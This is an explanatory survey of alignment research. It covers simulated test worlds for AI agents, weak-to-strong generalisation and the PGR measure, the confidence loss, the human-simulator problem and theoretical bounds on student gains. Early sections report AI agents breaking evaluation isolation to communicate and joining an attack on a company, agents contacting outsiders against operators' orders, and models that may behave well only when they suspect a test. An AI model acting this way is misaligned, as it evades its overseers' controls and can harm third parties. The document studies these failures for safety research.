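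The agents' ignorance limits what they could do if they escaped and helps keep the test valid. Cannell warns that an agent which had absorbed much of the internet and knew it was in a simulation would be hard to contain and could spoil the test. Even an agent that had never heard of computers might believe in a god who rewards kindness after death, and the judges could not tell whether it acted out of kindness or for the reward. He therefore wants worlds without such religions, or with gods who judge people on something unrelated to altruism.

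Cannell had brain-like systems in mind and doubted that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, would reach human-level ability in their existing form. Models trained on the internet break several of his premises:

- They are not born in the world. They arrive with the concepts of simulation and AI testing, and may even have read his proposal.
- They bring dangerous knowledge with them, so a primitive setting no longer limits what they could do outside it.
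- They have already learned from human judgement, during training on preferences.

Like Cannell's believer, a language model that suspects it is being tested has a reason to behave well that may disappear in deployment.

The proposal also has a difficulty that applies whether or not the agents are language models. Cannell argues that training data largely determine what sort of mind a design produces. If so, an agent that grew up among magicians may turn out very differently from the agent people would deploy, which would have the same design but learn from the internet. He proposes testing designs in many worlds of increasing complexity until researchers can predict how the designs' alignment changes with scale and setting. That could work, but the case for deployment would then depend on predictions that the closed worlds could not fully test.

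The agents in hide-and-seek already meet Cannell's condition of ignorance, but they can't bargain, lie or pass laws. Language models can do these things, largely because their training text shows how people do them. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests, as a compromise, using models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B. These could hold a conversation, but their training text would contain nothing about later experiments. Researchers would still have to check whether the results held for the models that companies deploy.

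Cannell's plan includes running many copies of a world in parallel and branching the most informative ones, and this part would work with today's models. Researchers could save a town on the evening before its first theft, run 20 copies from that point and prevent the theft in half of them. This would test what the theft caused without requiring 20 complete runs. Because all the copies would share a past, the result would apply only to that town until the researchers repeated the experiment in others.

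### Comparison with a real attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other during an evaluation communicated anyway and joined in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The attack lasted several days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the AI evaluation organisation METR carried out at OpenAI's offices.

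It is unclear whether any simulation predicted this. GovSim, the naming game and the first Emergence World study did not, because their agents either had a permitted way to talk or no way at all, and so had no ban on communication to break. The Claude agents in Emergence World 2 kept trying to reach people outside after their operators forbade it, but that study came out in September. An earlier sign came from real training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that took part in the investigation, reports that OpenAI has described agents using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

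Researchers could study this kind of failure by building worlds that forbid agents to communicate but leave them a way to do it. They would then count the worlds in which agents use it and go on to do harm together. They would have to publish the expected result before a comparable event occurs in deployment to claim they had predicted it, because with enough varied worlds on record, someone can find a log that resembles almost any event after it has happened.

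## Weak-to-strong generalisation and how it is measured

In a simulated world, researchers often have to decide what counts as a crime or a functioning government. Weak-to-strong experiments use tasks with known correct answers, so researchers can score a model against answers they kept out of its training. Later studies have mostly kept the design that Burns and colleagues introduced in December 2023, along with their measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR).

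### The experiment and its measure

Burns and colleagues split each dataset in two. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on one half with correct labels. The supervisor then labelled the other half, making some mistakes. They fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels alone. They also fine-tuned a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels, and its score is the strong ceiling. All the language models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

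PGR compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student that does only as well as its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, or 100%. If the student does worse than its supervisor, PGR is negative.

A small side experiment on images illustrates the arithmetic. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier that identified 56.6% of the test pictures correctly. The student was a simple classifier that took as input the internal values of DINO, a network trained on unlabelled pictures. The student scored 60.7% after training on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% after training on correct ones.

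PGR = (60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6) = 4.1 / 7.1 ≈ 58%

The researchers repeated the test with a larger DINO network. This student was more accurate than the smaller one, scoring 64.2%, but its PGR was only 41.5% because its ceiling was higher, at 74.9%. PGR is the share of the gap between the weak supervisor's accuracy and the student's own ceiling that the student closes, so a more accurate student can have a lower PGR.

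### How PGR can mislead

PGR is unstable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 80%, the ceiling is 81% and the student's true accuracy is 80.5%, the true PGR is 50%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance can easily move the student's measured score by 1.3 points, which would change PGR to 180% or −80% even if the other two scores were exact. With a gap of 20 points, the same error would move PGR by only 6 or 7 points.

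An average over many datasets has the same weakness, because one dataset with a tiny gap can dominate it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports an average PGR of −337% for one training method, with GPT-2 as the supervisor and a small Qwen model as the student. Narrow gaps probably contributed to that figure, since accuracy cannot fall below zero. Burns and colleagues report medians across their language datasets, which are less sensitive to datasets with tiny gaps.

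The ceiling can also be too low or too high. Careless training of the ceiling model lowers the ceiling and inflates PGR. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is 75%, but if better training would have brought the ceiling model to 90%, the true PGR is 50%. The ceiling can be too high because Burns and colleagues think of it as "everything the strong model knows", but a model may also learn something new from thousands of correct labels. A student that showed everything it knew would then still have a PGR below 100%.

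PGR also does not show whether the weak labels helped, because it leaves out how well the large model performs without them. On chess puzzles, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same large model without fine-tuning, so training on weak labels had hidden ability the model already showed. On seven language tasks, putting a few weakly labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning on weak labels for the largest students, and sometimes better.

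Correct answers can also leak into the experiment when researchers use them to choose between methods. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked results against correct answers many times during development. As a safeguard, they kept the full GPT-4 model and about half of the language datasets out of that process.

### Language, chess and reward modelling

The language tasks came from 22 datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. Burns and colleagues turned them into two-way choices, such as whether a proposed answer is right, and balanced them so that guessing would score 50%. Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. They recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak and the student far larger, and the largest students often recovered more than half. PGR rose with student size. This is encouraging because people will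 have to supervise increasingly capable models while their own abilities stay much the same.

The trend was the opposite on chess puzzles, which gave the moves of a game so far and asked for the best next move. PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor was only a little smaller than the student, but it was close to zero for the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, PGR was lower with larger students.

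The third task was to predict which of two replies a person prefers, using the data that trained ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size.

This poor result matters most for alignment because developers use reward models to align their systems. If an assistant becomes more capable than the people comparing its replies, those people are the weak supervisors and the reward model is the student. A science classifier that gets one question in ten wrong may still be useful, but an assistant trained on the scores of a reward model with the same error rate can learn to exploit its mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not train an assistant against it, so they don't know how much damage the errors would do. They conclude that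 training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

They could not explain why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks. Reward modelling remained difficult for newer models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that the 23% Anthropic's two human researchers recovered on chat tasks was their best result from four earlier methods.

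### Letting the student disagree

To discourage the student from copying its supervisor's mistakes, Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is the number that training reduces, and theirs is lower when the student sticks to its own view:

L = CE( f(x), (1 − α)·f_w(x) + α·f̂(x) )

For a yes/no question x, f(x) is the student's probability of "yes" and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. The term f̂(x) is the student's answer rounded to 1 or 0, with the threshold set so that half of each batch rounds to 1. CE is cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student's probability equals the target. The target here is a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's rounded answer, in proportions set by the weight α.

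Suppose a supervisor gives a probability of 0.3 that a proposed answer to a science question is correct. The student gives 0.8, which rounds to 1.

| α | Target | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain fine-tuning) | 0.30 | Moves from "yes" towards "no" |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65 | Stays with "yes", less confidently |
| 0.75 | 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825 | Becomes slightly more confident of "yes" |

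Once α reaches 0.5, even a fully confident weak label can no longer move the target to the supervisor's side of the midpoint. Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. This gives the student time to learn from the weak labels what the task is before its own predictions get their full weight in the target.

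The gains were largest when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student, where the median PGR on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The method depends on the student being right more often than the supervisor when they disagree. When the student is wrong, the same calculation helps preserve its mistake. This may be why the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning with smaller students. It also helped little or did some harm on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. The rule for setting the threshold is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers. This rule made little difference in most cases but a large one in a few, so extending the method to open-ended tasks such as writing code would not be straightforward.

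### Smaller steps and unlabelled text

Chess results were good when the gap between supervisor and student was small and poor when it was wide, so Burns and colleagues tried crossing a wide gap in several steps. In this procedure, called bootstrapping, a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels new data for one larger still. They used two intermediate models, with 50,000 new puzzles for each step. Bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the largest students. Accuracy also kept rising with student size, whereas it had levelled off when a small supervisor trained a large student directly.

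Alignment researchers had long discussed a similar plan, in which people align a slightly superhuman system and use it to help align a more capable one. The chess result gives that plan some support. In preliminary tests, however, the method produced only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling. PGR on those tasks had not fallen as the gap widened, so there was less reason to expect smaller steps to help.

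A chain of models can also pass errors along. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) tried a chain from a weak model through GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini. This partly protected GPT-4o mini's accuracy, but the weak model's answers still lowered it too much. The researchers also tried training on the strong model's own answers alongside the weak ones, as a rough substitute for the confidence loss. This improved accuracy, but GPT-4o mini then picked up less of the intended style, so reinforcing a student's own answers can also limit what it learns from its supervisor.

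For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without the human preferences. They hoped this would bring out whatever the model already knew about judging replies. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. It reached 30–40% when they also stopped training at the best moment, but finding that moment required the correct answers, which a real supervisor wouldn't have. Some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the text may have given the student help that a weak supervisor could not provide.

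Most of the other methods the researchers tried did not help, including rewording the questions, adding random noise to the labels and limiting how far training could change the model's weights. Keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were only about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70–80% accurate. The researchers didn't tune these methods thoroughly, so some might still work.

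### Repeating the experiment with open models

The basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's private models. The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiment with openly available models, using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights as the supervisor and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion as the student. The student outperformed the supervisor on 21 of the 25 datasets. On the other 4, the supervisor, student and ceiling model were all nearly perfect, so there was no gap to recover. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) followed the same procedure with other open models and found larger gains on tasks where the supervisor and student were less similar.

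The improvements have held up less well. In the EleutherAI tests, the confidence loss did better than plain fine-tuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant. Having the student relabel its own training data and then training a fresh copy on the new labels didn't help consistently. Removing labels that looked suspicious generally made performance worse.

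Other studies of the confidence loss are mixed:

- *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* found no benefit when GPT-2 supervised a Qwen model of 7 billion weights. The average PGR was 29.5% with plain fine-tuning and 29.4% with the confidence loss. For a Llama model of 8 billion weights, it fell from 16.7% to 15.1%.
- The same study found gains on images, including a rise from 14.3% to 22.3% for one pair of models.
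- *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found a slight benefit when both supervisor and student were GPT-2 models and the data concerned harmlessness.

None of these students was close to GPT-4 in size, and EleutherAI notes that OpenAI also found little effect in models the size of EleutherAI's. These studies are therefore weak evidence against the jump from 25% to nearly 80%, but they suggest that a developer working with smaller models shouldn't expect a jump that large.

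EleutherAI also suggests that plain weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, the ceiling model must have learned the rest from its correct labels, and better use of weak labels would not close the gap. Alternatively, researchers may not have found the right method yet. PGR can't distinguish between these explanations, because a student that knows more than it shows gets the same score as one that never knew the answer. To tell them apart, researchers would need an independent measure of what the student knew before training.

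### Tests on safety tasks

Few of the 22 language datasets resemble the judgements that people would need from an aligned system. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) used three tasks closer to those judgements: recognising unsafe prompts, continuing a text without toxic language, and deciding whether a passage from a privacy policy was relevant to a question. Students outperformed their supervisors on all three.

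For the unsafe prompts, the small version of GPT-2 supervised the medium one. The researchers then trained several supervisors on different samples of the data and combined their votes to produce better labels.

| Labels | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 18.1% |
| Several supervisors voting | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.863 | 17.4% |

Voting improved the student, yet PGR fell because the supervisors improved more. Anyone who chose between the methods by PGR would pick the one that produced the worse safety classifier. The differences are small enough to be noise, but PGR can also rank methods wrongly in this way when the differences are large.

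The PGR for toxicity should be 63%, not the 37% that Ye and colleagues report. Average toxicity was 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling model, so the student closed 0.037 of the 0.059 gap between supervisor and ceiling. The reported 37% is the share of the gap that remained.

In the pilot's sample outputs, one student continued a sentence about motion sickness in virtual reality with a passage that included "i am a black knight in the face of the world". This counted as non-toxic, with a score of 0.455 against a cut-off of 0.5. When asked how to build a website that plays adult videos automatically, the ceiling model refused, while the supervisor and the student produced unrelated sentences about gratitude. Low toxicity means little in a model that can't write a coherent reply. Models this small also have few latent capabilities to bring out, so the pilot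 provides little evidence about whether weak labels could make a capable model safer.

### Using only some of the weak labels

A weak label can do harm when the student can already answer the question correctly. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried to identify those cases and leave out the weak label. They recorded which questions the student answered correctly in ARC, a separate set of science questions with correct labels, then trained a classifier to predict whether the student would get a question right.

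On the target task, the student used its own answer as the label whenever the classifier's estimate was above 80%. Otherwise, it used the weak label, shifted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The student was a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. SciQ contains science questions, BoolQ contains yes/no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA tests common sense about short texts. The last three columns of the table give PGR.

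| Supervisor | Dataset | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46.0% | 61.0% | 64.8% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 3.9% | −10.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21.4% | 27.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 44.8% | 59.4% | 70.8% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 17.6% | 32.9% | 40.7% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21.2% | 20.9% | 44.6% |

The selective method did best in all six comparisons. The confidence loss failed clearly on BoolQ, where the student scored 62.2%, below its GPT-2 supervisor's 64.9%. The ceiling was 25 points above the supervisor, so a small gap does not explain the failure. After plain fine-tuning, the student was only one point better than its supervisor, so the predictions that the confidence loss reinforced were probably not much more reliable than the supervisor's labels.

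The comparison is not quite fair, because only the selective method had correct labels from ARC. Lang and colleagues tested how much those labels helped without selection, using Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor. On SciQ, the labels alone raised PGR from 45% to 64%, against 71% for the full method. ARC and SciQ both consist of science questions, so some of that gain may have come from training on correct answers to similar questions. On CosmosQA, the labels alone raised PGR only from 21% to 30%, against 45% for the full method, so selection seems to have mattered more there.

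To help supervise superhuman models, the classifier would have to work on unfamiliar and difficult questions. Lang and colleagues tested this by training the classifier on ARC alone and applying it to other datasets. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a question the student gets right above one the student gets wrong, so guessing scores 50%. The classifier scored 89% on SciQ and 80% on CosmosQA, but only 64% on Winogrande, a harder test of common sense, and 48% on GSM8K, which contains mathematics problems.

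Lang and colleagues describe this as a degree of generalisation across tasks and difficulties. That is fair for the reading and science questions, but on mathematics the classifier did no better than chance. Even when they trained it on mathematics problems with correct answers, it reached only 69%. A supervisor who used the version trained on ARC to check mathematics would accept the student's right and wrong answers about equally often. People supervising a more capable system would face a similar problem, because they would most need the classifier for questions they couldn't check themselves, and those are the questions they couldn't train it on.

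## Why a student can outperform its teacher

Training pushes a student towards all of its supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones (many papers call the supervisor the teacher). A student that matched its supervisor on every possible question would repeat all of the supervisor's mistakes, and its PGR would be zero. Yet the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments nearly always did better than their supervisors, so something must have kept them from copying everything.

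The students probably outperformed their teachers because the teachers' mistakes were harder to learn than the task. The students trained on a limited number of examples for only a few passes, which favours whatever is easiest to learn. Much of the task was probably familiar from pretraining, so the students needed the labels only to bring out what they had already learned. To copy the mistakes as well, a student would have to learn when a small model makes them, and pretraining helped little with that.

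### Signs of partial copying

The students did copy some mistakes, as their rate of agreement with their supervisors shows. If a supervisor gets 70% of yes/no questions right, a perfect student would agree with it on only those 70%. A student that agrees with 95% of the supervisor's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones agrees with it on 84.5% of questions overall. That student gets 78.5% of the questions right, which is better than its supervisor even though it repeats more than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

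After plain fine-tuning on language tasks, chess and reward modelling, the student's agreement with its supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. This agreement also increased during training. In reward modelling with a wide gap between the models, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had seen every example once. The students were learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes and applying it to new questions, rather than memorising examples over many passes as in ordinary overfitting. On language tasks, stopping training when accuracy against the correct answers peaked would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points.

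Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. This is good evidence that the mistakes were hard to copy. The confidence loss, which gives weight to the student's own answers, reduced the copying further. In a few cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than its supervisor's answers.

### Mistakes of the same number and different kinds

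If copying depends on how learnable the mistakes are, changing the kind of mistake should change the result even when the number stays the same. Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers trained on a mid-sized model's internal values for the SciQ science questions. The student could use all of those values and the supervisor only some of them, so the student could reproduce any of the supervisor's mistakes exactly by ignoring the values the supervisor lacked. The student ended up barely better than its supervisor.

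The researchers then took the correct labels and flipped some at random, until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's. This time the student was substantially more accurate than its labels. Imagine 100 questions that look alike to the student and have the same answer. If 30 labels are wrong at random, the other 70 are still right, and a student that gives the most common label to the whole group gets all 100 right. But if a supervisor is wrong about every question of a certain type, all the labels in that group are wrong, and more examples of that type only make the student more confident in the wrong answer.

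In a version that combined random and systematic mistakes, the researchers flipped some of a supervisor's labels at random. The student performed about as well as the supervisor had before the flips. It had learned the supervisor's systematic mistakes but not the random ones.

Other tests kept the number of wrong labels the same but changed which questions received them, such as the longest questions or those the ceiling model was least sure about. PGR varied widely between these tests. Students learned to repeat errors on the longest questions much faster than errors made by a small model, presumably because length is easy for a network to detect. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how useful a set of labels will be. Combining several people's labels would cancel some of their individual errors, but it would not correct an error they all make.

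### The human simulator

Burns and colleagues also made copying as easy as they could by including the supervisor's answer in every prompt, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match every label by repeating one word from the prompt.

Average PGR was 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. With the confidence loss it was 4.6%, plus or minus 10.8 percentage points, compared with about 80% on the original tasks. The 4.6% average is therefore compatible with no improvement, although the confidence loss did help on several individual tasks.

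A model that predicts people well might learn to give the answer its human supervisor would give, even when that answer isn't in the prompt and the model has better information. Alignment researchers call such a model a human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 examples and get 900 right. A student that always gives the true answer matches 900 labels, while a perfect simulator matches all 1,000. The two differ only on the 100 examples people got wrong, where training on these labels rewards the simulator. Collecting more labels of the same kind would add to its advantage.

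A student could still learn to give the true answer instead of its supervisor's if the true answer were much easier to learn. Simulating a person requires predicting what that person would notice and miss, which may be harder than answering the question. But today's students' difficulty copying small models is only weak evidence that future models will have trouble copying people, because language models train on enormous amounts of human writing.

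In an experiment, a simulator is easy to detect because its PGR is close to zero. Without correct answers to compare with, people would see only a model that agreed with them on everything they checked.

### When disagreement means improvement

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) formalised as a theorem the idea that a student improves by failing to copy its teacher. The theorem covers tasks whose answer is a number, such as an essay score. The student keeps the representation it learned in pretraining, and fine-tuning selects from a set of functions that convert it into a number.

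Let t be the function that gives the true answers, w the supervisor's function and s the student's. Let d(f, g) be the average of (f(x) − g(x))² over all questions x. The theorem states that

d(s, t) ≤ d(w, t) − d(s, w)

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between student and supervisor. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15.

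In an invented example, two essays both deserve 4 points, but the supervisor gives them 1 and 3, so its average squared error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The essays look the same to the student, so it must give them the same score. The score closest to the labels is 2, which makes the disagreement between student and supervisor (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The student's error is 4, which equals the supervisor's error minus the disagreement. The student improves on the supervisor because it cannot reproduce the inconsistency between the two scores, though it still learns the supervisor's tendency to mark too low.

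The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The student's set of functions contains the truth, t.
- The set is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two functions in it is also in it. This holds if fine-tuning adjusts only a final linear layer.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's over all questions, and not just over a sample.

The proof treats functions as points in space. The student is the point in the set nearest to w, which mathematicians call the projection of w onto the set. Both s and t are in the set, so by convexity every point on the line between them is too. Move a small fraction λ of the way from s to t. The squared distance to w becomes

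d(w, s) − 2λ·E[(w − s)(t − s)] + λ²·d(s, t)

where E is the average over questions. Since s is the nearest point, this can't be less than d(w, s). For very small λ the last term is negligible, so E[(w − s)(t − s)] must be zero or negative. Geometrically, the angle at s between the directions to w and t is at least a right angle. Now expand the supervisor's error around s:

d(w, t) = d(w, s) + d(s, t) − 2·E[(w − s)(t − s)]

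The final term is never negative, so d(w, t) is at least d(w, s) + d(s, t). Rearranging this inequality gives the theorem. The inequality is the form Pythagoras' theorem takes for a triangle with an angle of 90 degrees or more.

The theorem is about numerical scores rather than yes/no answers, but it fits the experiments on different kinds of mistakes. If the student can reproduce every mistake, it ends up agreeing with the supervisor, and the theorem guarantees no gain. The student can fit almost none of the mistakes when they are random, so nearly all of the supervisor's error shows up as disagreement between the two.

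### How the guarantee fails

If the truth lies outside the student's set, the theorem needs extra terms, which can be larger than the gain. Suppose the supervisor's error is again 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.05, but the best function in the student's set has an error of 0.01. The extra terms in the proof then add up to at least 0.11, so the student may be worse than its supervisor.

Charikar and colleagues produced such a case by swapping the models, so that a capable network supervised a poor one. The disagreement between them then measured how much accuracy the student had lost. The same thing happened without a swap when both networks had little pretraining data, because the eight-layer network learned a worse representation than the two-layer one. In this theory, "strong" therefore refers to the quality of a model's representation, not its size. Someone who knew only that the student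 and supervisor disagreed could not tell which was better.

On real data, the gain roughly tracked the disagreement, but the simple bound did not hold. When the researchers trained a student to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat, its error exceeded the bound with each of eight supervisors, for example 1.07 against a bound of 0.90. On a solubility dataset, the bound was sometimes negative, which is impossible for a squared error. The bound was still somewhat useful for choosing between supervisors, since the one with the lowest bound produced the best student on two of the three molecular datasets. But calculating it requires the supervisor's true error, which people supervising a superhuman model would not know.

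The convexity assumption is also doubtful, because fine-tuning a whole network, as Burns and colleagues did, does not generally search a convex set. The theorem therefore does not apply to their main experiments, although the predicted pattern did persist in small artificial tests with three kinds of non-convex set. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification, including training with cross-entropy, so the restriction to numerical scores matters less than it did. The paper also replaced the convexity assumption by considering weighted averages of k strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows. But developers usually fine-tune only one model, and the error term may then be large.

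Without assumptions like these, improvement is possible but not guaranteed. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived limits in both directions for classification. If D is the disagreement between the two models' predicted probabilities and C is a constant, then

supervisor's error − C√D ≤ student's error ≤ supervisor's error + C√D

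A student can be much better than its supervisor only if D is large, but training on weak labels reduces D. If training continues until D is close to zero, the student will be about as good as its supervisor. Yao and colleagues saw this when they trained models to recognise which of two replies was less harmful. As they increased the number of passes over the weak labels, their larger students became less accurate. The largest GPT-2 model eventually fell below the 90.95% accuracy of the smallest, which had supervised it.

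They found a similar limit for calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. As the student disagrees less with its supervisor, its calibration approaches the supervisor's. In these tests the smaller models were better calibrated, so extra training improved the students' calibration while making them less accurate. A developer who monitored only calibration would have thought the extra training was helping.

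### Correcting labels and filling gaps

The disagreement bound assumes that every question has a label. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) also considers supervisors that leave some questions unanswered. (This is a different Lang from the one who tested selective labels.) In the paper's example, the supervisor is a crude rule for film reviews. The rule labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label.

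The rule would label "an incredible waste of two hours" positive, but it would correctly label the paraphrase "a horrible waste of two hours" negative. A student that treats the two as equivalent can't match both labels. If enough of the mislabelled reviews have correctly labelled paraphrases, a student that adopts the wrong labels loses more matches than it gains. Training then favours the right answer for both, which corrects the wrong label. The same student will also give the right answer for "a complete waste of two hours", which the rule leaves unlabelled. The researchers call the first effect pseudolabel correction and the second coverage expansion.

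Both effects depend on the student. A student that only counts words can match every label by giving weight to "incredible" and "horrible" and ignoring all other words. It then copies all the rule's mistakes and learns nothing about the unlabelled reviews.

The theory measures how well paraphrases connect correctly labelled reviews to mislabelled ones with a number c. Roughly, any large enough group containing a share p of the correctly labelled reviews must have paraphrases among at least a share c·p of the mislabelled ones. Let α be the supervisor's error rate. Suppose also that the student gives every review the same label as all its paraphrases, and that it fits the weak labels well enough. Then

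student's error ≤ disagreement + α·(1 − 1.5c)

With no connections, c is zero and the formula gives the obvious limit, which allows the student to be wrong wherever it disagrees with the supervisor or the supervisor is wrong. A larger c lowers the limit. A more general version of the theorem lets the student treat some paraphrases differently.

The researchers tested the theory on IMDb film reviews. Their student was a simple classifier that used representations from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model. The disagreement and student error in the table are the worst of five training runs, and the limit comes from a tighter version of the formula.

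| True sentiment | Rule's error | c | Disagreement | Calculated limit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The calculated limits correctly separated the two cases. On negative reviews, the student corrected most of the rule's mistakes. On positive reviews, it disagreed with the rule far more often but did slightly worse than the rule, which means many of its disagreements must have been new mistakes. On reviews that the rule left unlabelled, the student's error rate was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

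Disagreement raises the limit in this formula but lowers it in the theorem of Charikar and colleagues. The two results are compatible because only the assumptions of Charikar and colleagues guarantee that any disagreement remaining after training is a move towards the truth. In the theory of Lang and colleagues, a disagreement may be either a correction or a new mistake.

The evidence for their theory so far comes from a small set of tests. Finding the exact value of c is impractical, so the researchers estimated it with a search that may have missed the worst-connected groups. The mechanism fails when mislabelled examples have too few correctly labelled neighbours. For example, if human reviewers miss every instance of some security flaw, every program with that flaw is wrongly labelled as safe, and similar programs reinforce the mistake.

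### Confident errors in the supervisor's blind spots

A supervisor may also be unsure about a whole type of question. Its labels there give little guidance, so the student must rely on what it learned elsewhere and may be confidently wrong. Average accuracy can hide this. Suppose a supervisor scores 80% on 1,000 questions and its student scores 90%. Of the student's 100 errors, 40 could be confident mistakes on the 50 questions about which the supervisor was least sure. People in the supervisor's position would struggle to catch them. The bounds above can't rule this out, because they limit only the average error over a set of questions.

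Researchers have begun to count these errors separately. An April 2026 study compared four ways of training a strong model with weak supervision, using two datasets of preferences about safety and helpfulness, and looked for warning signs. The best one it considered was the variance of the strong model's confidence scores. How closely the two models' scores moved together was also informative, but less so. Variance would be convenient because calculating it doesn't require correct answers. However, the finding is a correlation, so reducing the variance might not reduce the errors.

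The confidence loss could make blind-spot errors worse. Suppose the supervisor gives a probability of 0.5 that an answer is correct, while the student wrongly leans towards "yes". With the weight that Burns and colleagues used for their largest students, the training target becomes 0.875, so the student learns to be confident in a mistake it was only leaning towards. Their median PGR of nearly 80% doesn't measure how often this happened. Researchers could check by separately scoring students trained with and without the confidence loss on the questions where the supervisor was least certain.

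## Easy-to-hard generalisation

A model shows easy-to-hard generalisation when it does well on hard problems after training only on easy ones with correct labels. In weak-to-strong training, the model also trains on hard problems, but some of the labels are wrong. Easy-to-hard generalisation is difficult because the test problems differ from the training problems, not because the model might learn to copy label errors.

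A real supervisor creates both problems. Suppose a teacher marks 100 physics answers as right or wrong. She marks the 70 easier ones correctly but makes mistakes on 10 of the 30 hardest. If a developer trains a model on all 100 marks, 10 of the labels are wrong, and the model may learn the teacher's systematic errors. Keeping only the 70 easier answers removes the wrong labels but leaves none for the hard questions, which need them most. In practice, a few mistakes would remain even in the smaller set, because the teacher does not always know which questions are beyond her.

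### What makes a question hard

To run an experiment, researchers have to sort questions by difficulty, and the common measures disagree. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used six measures based on people's view of a question:

- the school grade it is meant for
- an expert's rating
- the kind of thinking it requires, from recall to evaluation
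- the length of the question
- the length of the answer
- the number of reasoning steps

The seventh measure of hardness was based on how much probability smaller models gave the right answer. For nearly every measure, models did worse on the questions that scored as harder, so those measures capture some real difficulty. But the correlations between the measures were fairly low, so a question can be hard by one measure and easy by another.

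Burns and colleagues defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that answers it correctly, provided every larger model does too. They also asked GPT-4 which of two questions was easier. Its rankings agreed fairly well with people's on mathematics but less so on some language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard, although the extra context can make them easier for a small model.

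Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the published results of more than 4,000 models on each benchmark. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in its simplest form:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

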